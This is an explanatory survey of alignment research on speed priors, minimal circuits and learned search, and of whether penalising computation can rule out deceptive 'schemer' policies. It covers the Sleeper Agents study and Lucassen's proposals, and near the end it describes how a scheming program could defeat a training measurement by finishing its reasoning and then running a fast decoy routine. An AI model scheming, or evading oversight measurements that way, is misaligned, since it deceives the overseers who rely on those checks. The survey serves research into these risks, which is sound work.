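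A reader replied that a good method of compression is itself the kind of inner algorithm the argument needs. A program that takes up only kilobytes can compute chess endgame databases that can take up petabytes. A system balancing space against time might store the most common endgames in a few megabytes and compute the rest as needed. If it had to play many board games, it could learn the general method once and adapt it to each. This suggests that the best solution mixes stored answers with computation, and that Shah's objection rules out only part of the search.

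Another commenter, discussing learned search more generally, noted that a circuit can be dangerous without searching if it implements the same policy as an agent that does search. A stored policy can therefore still be deceptive, but Christiano's original argument applies again because the gates for a stored policy no longer have to run anything else. If some of those gates only determine whether the circuit complies, and it always complies on the task, we can remove them.

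### Does training favour a search?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes the first assumption for real networks. The usual reason to expect a learned search is that it compresses a complicated policy. The network stores an objective and a way of finding policies that achieve it, instead of storing the policy itself. The post argues that this compression is an advantage only if the amount of computation doesn't matter.

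It gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until the items happen to be in order. Bogosort is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten items. If a shuffle takes n steps for n items and a simple conventional method takes n² steps, bogosort takes (n − 1)! times as long. Under Kt, the extra time adds 18.5 bits for ten items and 56.8 bits for twenty, so a conventional program can be up to that much longer and still score better. M favors bogosort for lists of any length.

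The post illustrates a network's fixed budget with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. A network that compared 1,000 candidate plans in parallel would have only 100,000 operations per step and 100 bytes of memory for each plan. It could often do better by using the whole budget for one good policy. According to the post, training is unlikely to favour short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

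The post allows some exceptions. A network solving randomly generated mazes, for example, may have no shortcuts to learn, so it might have to search. Evolution may also have favoured search in humans because a genome has room for only a short description of a brain. Future training methods could have a similar bottleneck.

Much of the discussion was about what "search" means. The post means a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the word for any general method that takes a problem and returns a solution. He considers listing possible actions and checking each one a very inefficient form of search. He says people solving hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, which help with a huge range of problems. The post's author replied that someone who considers a few dozen possibilities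 is not searching very much. Some methods try no candidates at all, such as Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations directly.

Wentworth's meaning is closer to what Hubinger's argument needs. A method that goes straight from examples to a policy, without comparing candidates, could still produce a scheming one. The 2022 post is therefore evidence against one kind of learned search, but it does not rule out a network having a general method of producing policies.

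The figure of 50 serial steps also describes only one pass through a network. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning gets up to 50,000 serial steps and can consider alternatives one after another. One sceptic of learned search has conceded that it isn't prohibitively hard for networks to implement optimization algorithms internally. But the sceptic said this doesn't show that a trained model produces most of its answers that way, and distinguished it from the loop in which a model writes one token after another.

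The lookup-table view also has defenders in newer debates. In the comments on *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, one participant argued that shallow circuits are compatible with generalisation, citing a network, probably with only one layer, that learned modular arithmetic. A second participant replied that modular arithmetic is not very complicated, and that deep generalisation would mean fitting a rich model of the world into relatively few circuits. The second participant thought many shallow circuits might also represent such a model, but expected any resulting alignment to hold only on inputs like those in training.

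When a reader asked how the 2022 post fits with Hubinger's theorem, its author called them mostly independent. Hubinger asks whether a speed penalty can rule out deception in every case, whereas the post is about what training usually produces. Gradient descent also doesn't select for the smallest circuit. The author thought it favours parameters with a small sum of squares, and that a similar theorem probably holds for that preference too.

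The merging proof also works for measures other than size. Suppose training considers networks of one fixed shape whose average performance is at least B, and picks the one with the lowest score on any given measure. Merging the tasks changes neither the measure nor the performance condition, so training picks the same network. To conclude that this network is deceptive, we would still need evidence that it searches for policies and that the search finds a deceptive one.

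A similar issue came up in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, in which Belrose and Pope (2024) disputed the argument that schemers are likely because so many different goals could motivate them. One of the pair objected that circuit priors are irrelevant to deep learning because a network's size and running time are fixed. Hubinger replied that it is trivially easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and the critic asked for an example. Hubinger is right about the merging theorem, but the objection still applies to the first assumption. Hubinger expected a search because it saves gates, but a search can't reduce the number of gates in a network of fixed size.

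Hubinger also cited the Sleeper Agents study, in which researchers deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into models. Later safety training removed it from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger took this as strong evidence that training doesn't naturally remove deceptive reasoning. A critic answered that the researchers had planted the behaviour, so the result provides very little evidence about deception that a model develops in pursuit of a goal. The experiments also didn't test a preference for small circuits, so they don't help answer Christiano's question.

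### Which search is to blame?

Hubinger argued that a minimal circuit may learn internally and so produce deceptive optimizers. By June 2021 Christiano considered this a reasonably convincing answer to the 2018 question, but then asked whether the search for the smallest circuit is ever itself responsible for deception. In Hubinger's example that search does not seem to be responsible, because a second search, inside the circuit, finds the deceptive policy.

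The distinction matters because if the outer search is safe, one possible remedy is to make the inner search equally safe. The 2021 follow-up post gives this as the second way Hubinger's argument could fail. Gradient descent can also modify the inner learner, so if training penalizes computation, the penalty might push the learner towards fast policies. However, a penalty on total computation still allows a search that uses little computation but finds a slow policy, as in the comparison between A and S. Christiano called it totally unclear whether a speed-based approach could apply to searches within searches, but thought the idea plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample was no reason to abandon it.

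## Attempts to make a learned search inherit the speed penalty

In 2022 James Lucassen, mentored by Hubinger, tried to find a speed prior that still applies when the selected program runs its own search. Under this prior, which Lucassen called P\*, the best-scoring search that could do the task would itself use P\* to choose among programs. That search would inherit the speed penalty, as would any search inside it. Lucassen would also have accepted a prior that successive levels of search approached without reaching, but reported that roughly none of the attempts worked.

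### Where a search spends its time

Suppose a search tests n candidate programs and then runs the winner on the real input. Lucassen breaks down its total running time r as

r = n × (m + f + l) + f\*

Here m is the time to generate a candidate, f the time to run it as a test, l the time to score the result, and f\* the time for the winner's final run. If generating, testing and scoring each take 100 steps per candidate, these stages take 300,000 steps in total for 1,000 candidates. If the winner's final run takes 200 steps instead of 100, the total rises by only 0.03 percent. The winner's test run would also take 100 steps longer, and the two increases together add about 0.001 bits under Kt.

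The penalty has almost no influence on which candidate the search selects, but it has more effect on the candidates as a group. If they all ran in 50 steps instead of 100, the search would save about a sixth of its time, and testing fewer candidates would save even more. A speed penalty therefore favours searches that consider only a few quick programs, and in the extreme case it leads back to lookup tables.

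This changes if the search happens once and the winner then handles many inputs. After 3,000 inputs, running the winner has taken as long as the search did, so a winner that took twice as long on each input would increase the total time by half. The difficult case is a model that has to search again for each new task, like the circuit in Hubinger's theorem.

### Dovetailing as a model of learned search

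Lucassen first modelled the inner search as dovetailing, which runs a growing list of programs side by side. Each round has three steps:

1. Add the next L programs to the list, in order of length.
2. Run every program on the list for another K steps.
3. Stop if a program has halted and fits the training data.

The k-th program joins in about round k/L and needs another t/K rounds to complete t steps. Since there are about 2^ℓ programs of up to ℓ bits, the search selects the program with the lowest value of

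2^ℓ / L + t / K

This is a weighted sum of running time and the exponential of length, whereas Levin search minimises the product 2^ℓ × t. If S is 1,000 bits long, dovetailing finds A before S only if L/K is greater than about 2^1022.

The ratio L/K determines how the search trades length against time. To find P\* among dovetailers, Lucassen needed a ratio for which the best-scoring dovetailer uses that same ratio. One obstacle is that a dovetailer must store its ratio, and the number of bits needed varies erratically. Lucassen counts one bit for a ratio of 2 but about 13 for 1.01, because it is 101/100 in lowest terms.

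Running time causes a bigger problem. After R rounds, a dovetailer has taken about K × L × R²/2 steps, because programs that joined later have run for less time. If the k-th program runs for t steps, the dovetailer finds it fastest when L/K = k/t, in about 2kt steps. Suppose only two programs solve a task: X, which is number 100 on the list and takes 10,000 steps, and Y, which is number 10,000 and takes 100 steps. The best ratio is 1/100 for finding X and 100 for finding Y, and either search takes about two million steps. If X took one step longer, Y would be faster to find, and the best ratio for solving the task would jump by a factor of 10,000.

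Lucassen expected jumps like this because the programs that solve a task may not include one for every mix of speed and simplicity, and because the available programs probably change from one level of search to the next. Lucassen also found no way to calculate a dovetailer's expected running time without knowing in advance where the solutions are.

Levin search comes closer to inheriting its own penalty. If it can test its answers, it takes less than 4 × 2^|q| times as long as any rival program q, ignoring the time spent switching between programs. Under Kt, its score is therefore worse than q's by at most its own length plus two bits. That gap could be hundreds of bits, so a search with a different internal rule might still score better. Even perfect inheritance wouldn't help in the running example, because Kt ranks S above A.

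Hutter's proof-searching method does select programs for speed. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) divides its running time into three parts: about five times the chosen program's proven time limit, some multiple of the time spent calculating that limit, and a fixed delay. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Hutter can bring the factor of five as close to one as desired, but the delay may be huge. On large enough inputs, the search is nearly as fast as the fastest provable program, but on any realistic training set the delay would dominate, and a speed penalty would favour a less careful search. Selecting for speed alone could also lead the search to choose a lookup table.

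Dovetailing may be a poor model of what training produces. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* predicts that it will be rare, because switching between programs takes time and memory, and more direct searches are probably faster. Lucassen agreed that a prior that strongly emphasises speed would favour a complex, well-informed search over a simple one.

### Circuits without shared gates

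A penalty on total circuit size can leave one part of the circuit larger than it needs to be. To make every part as small as possible, Lucassen proposed allowing each gate to send its output to only one place, though inputs can still go to many gates. In a circuit with one output, the gates then form a tree, and the circuit's size is essentially the length of a logical formula.

Lucassen argues that a tree can't share gates between tasks, so the smallest tree for a set of tasks must contain a separate subtree for each one. Each subtree would have to be the smallest solution to its task, because otherwise replacing it with a smaller one would shrink the whole tree. Lucassen offered this as a sketch, not a proof.

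The sketch works if each task has its own output, but not if the tasks share one. Suppose one task is to report whether an odd number of 20 input bits are 1, and the other is to give the opposite answer. Nineteen XOR gates solve the first task, and a twentieth can reverse the answer when an extra input bit signals the second task. Separate trees would need at least 38 gates. Hubinger's merged task also has a single policy that acts in every state, so the sketch doesn't show that trees avoid Hubinger's theorem.

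Restricting circuits to trees makes learned search take much more computation. If a search chooses a 1,000-bit program and each bit depends on the whole search, a tree needs a thousand copies of the search, one for each bit, while an ordinary circuit needs only one. The restriction might therefore discourage scheming by making search take too much computation, without making the search favour fast programs.

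Allowing each gate's output to be used only once also makes ordinary computations need many more gates. Even a one-bit adder normally uses one gate's output twice. In a circuit with 30 layers of two gates, where each gate reads both gates in the layer before, copying every shared gate turns the part that computes one final output into a tree of about a billion gates. A smaller formula might exist for a particular function, but Lucassen thought the restriction would probably prevent generalisation, because considering more hypotheses always takes more gates in a tree.

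One reader suggested searching ordinary circuits but penalizing each one for the size of its expanded tree. That size is easy to calculate, because a gate's expanded size is one plus the expanded sizes of the gates that feed it. The circuit could reuse intermediate results when it runs, but the prior would still penalize every reuse and so favour the same solutions as before.

### Cheaper tests and visible searches

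Another option is to make the winner's final run a larger share of the penalized computation. Lucassen proposed giving the model a tool that tests a candidate program on data chosen by the trainers and returns only its average score. The trainers would count only a small fraction of the computation inside the tool. They couldn't ignore it completely, because a candidate might run another search, which would then incur no penalty. Each additional level of search would be discounted again.

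In the example with 1,000 candidates, suppose the tool counts only a thousandth of the 200,000 steps for running and scoring them. Generating them still takes 100,000 steps, so the total is 100,300, and an extra 100 steps in the final run adds only 0.1 percent. The discount also weakens the pressure on the candidates as a group to run quickly, because halving all their running times would save 0.1 percent of the total instead of a sixth. Most of the penalty would fall on generating candidates, which favours programs that are easy to generate. Lucassen noted that this is close to a preference for simplicity.

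A model could also disguise unrelated computation as a test to get the discount. For a natural task that isn't already divided into subtasks, the trainers might not know what data the tool should use.

Lucassen's next proposal makes the search explicit. The model has two outputs, and the first indicates whether the second is an answer or a new program. If the second is a program, the trainers run it, and it can also output either an answer or another program. The speed penalty applies only to the last program in the chain, which gives the answer.

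It is hard to decide how much information about the input to give the model that writes each new program. If the model is given the input, it can work out the answer x without any penalty and then write a program that just returns x. S could reason for 10^15 steps this way and incur almost no penalty. If the model is given no information about the input, it can't adapt the program to the task, which is the purpose of the search. Lucassen didn't find a suitable compromise.

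The earlier programs in the chain could also be arbitrarily long and slow. A mild penalty on them would limit this, but it might make them search too few candidates and miss the fast ones. Lucassen thought this problem might be easier to solve, because the earlier searches would only have to keep fast programs among the candidates. The trainers could then apply a strong speed penalty at the last stage.

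### Measuring the final program

*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* also proposes penalizing only the last program, but without asking the model to reveal it. The trainers estimate when the last program started and penalize only the time after that. If the model didn't search, this becomes an ordinary speed penalty.

To find the starting point, the trainers copy the model and retrain the copy, under a slightly shorter time limit, to give the best answer it can that differs from the original's. They repeat this with progressively shorter limits until the copy gives an answer it had found before the last program began. In the example, this should happen when the limit reaches about 300,000 steps. The penalty would then apply to the last 100 steps, so a winner that took twice as long would incur twice the penalty.

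The post presents this only as evidence that a solution might exist in principle. The number of retrainings grows with the logarithm of the last program's running time, so each time the trainers calculate the penalty, A's million steps could require about 21 retrainings per task. Retraining might also change the search. If the model runs candidates in parallel or by dovetailing, there may be no single moment when the last program starts. The copy might also return an answer from much earlier in the search, which would make the last program seem slower than it was.

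A scheming program could also exploit the method. After finishing its strategic reasoning, it could start a short, fast routine that produces the answer, so that the trainers measure only that routine. The post suggests varying the time limits at random to expose such decoys, but warns against relying on outwitting a program that may be deceptive.

Computational hardness also limits what any such method can achieve. The minimum circuit size problem is to find the size of the smallest circuit that produces a given table of outputs. The post cites a 2020 result by Rahul Santhanam which, assuming an unproven conjecture, links the hardness of this problem to the existence of one-way functions. If training could always find the smallest circuit in polynomial time, private-key encryption would be impossible.

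This conclusion holds without the conjecture, because an efficient method for finding the smallest circuit would break pseudorandom generators, much as a fast algorithm for K^t would. But a speed penalty might still work on ordinary training tasks, or find circuits that are close to the smallest.

### Why standard fixed-point theorems do not apply

Lucassen's problem is to find a prior P\* such that, when P\* is used to select a search, the best-scoring search also uses P\* internally. P\* is then a fixed point of the map from the selection prior to the search's internal prior.

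Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes how much a prior emphasises speed. If the map is continuous, meaning that small changes in the outer prior cause only small changes in the inner one, some value must map to itself. If the map jumps, no value may do so. For example, it might send every value below 0.5 to 0.8 and every other value to 0.2, so that applying it repeatedly alternates between 0.8 and 0.2.

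The map from priors to priors is probably discontinuous, because a tiny change in the outer prior can change which search scores best. As the dovetailing example shows, two searches with nearly equal scores can be very different. A fixed point may still exist, but theorems about continuous maps can't prove that it does.

*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* describes Tarski's theorem as part of the usual approach for spaces of algorithms. The theorem doesn't require continuity in this sense, but the map has to preserve an order, so that more emphasis on speed in the outer search never leads to less emphasis on speed in the learned one. According to the post, it isn't clear how to set up such an order for learned searches.

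Lucassen's intuition suggests that the map may reverse the order. Fast searches tend to find simple programs because these are easy to reach. Simple searches tend to find fast programs because running many programs side by side takes less code than storing a list of those that never halt. Lucassen took this as a reason to hope for a fixed point between speed and simplicity. But the map in the numerical example above also reverses the order, and it jumps past the place where a fixed point would otherwise be.

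If training picked a search at random, with probability proportional to its weight, the average inner prior might change smoothly. A fixed point would then exist under suitable conditions, for example if the list of programs is finite and some search always has positive weight. But that fixed point might not be safe, because Lucassen also needed P\* to disfavour deception, and a prior can reproduce itself exactly while favouring S at every level.

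### Does the penalty have to be inherited?

Training might make the inner search favour fast programs even if the prior doesn't. Gradient descent could affect the search directly, and Christiano described another way in a 2021 comment. Suppose AI developers have a safe search method that works as well as the unsafe alternatives, and people judge a model's long-term forecasts partly by how the model produced them. Judges who understand why the safe method matters will trust its forecasts more, so training rewards the model for using that method internally. This requires the judges to know which method the model used.

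In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger responds to the inheritance objection by saying that simplicity priors may have the same problem, because the simplest search need not define simplicity the same way as the prior that selected it. No search can inherit M exactly, because M is incomputable. A dovetailer with L equal to K is very short, but its rule takes running time into account. Speed priors are therefore not uniquely flawed, although a simplicity prior's failure to be inherited may be no loss for safety, since M favours S anyway.

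One forum commenter suggested that the prior that best describes everyday objects in our universe may already pass itself on. People use much the same version of Occam's razor to understand brains, the things brains make and the processes that produced brains. This offers a place to look for P\* but doesn't provide a way to write it down.

*Exorcizing the Speed Prior* gives an argument, which it calls "very fake", that a learned search may have no advantage to begin with. It treats storing an answer and finding it by blind search as equally penalized under a measure like Kt. It also assumes that a cleverer search needs enough stored knowledge to cancel out the time it saves. A program that searches would then be no more probable than one that contains the answer.

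A commenter gave a counterexample. For a system of linear equations whose unknowns are 0 or 1, trying every combination takes exponential time, but Gaussian elimination takes polynomial time and needs only a short, fixed program. When a program has to solve many tasks, a search can rank far above a table of stored answers under Kt, so the argument fails there too and the inheritance problem remains.

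Even a search that did inherit the penalty might select for the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a time penalty "a double-edged sword". The penalty may make learned search less likely. But if a search does emerge and the intended goal takes a lot of computation to model, the penalty can favour a search with a substitute goal that is quicker to evaluate, even if an aligned search would do better when no penalty is applied. The comparison between A and S avoids this problem by assuming that A can look up its goal faster than S can work out how to behave.
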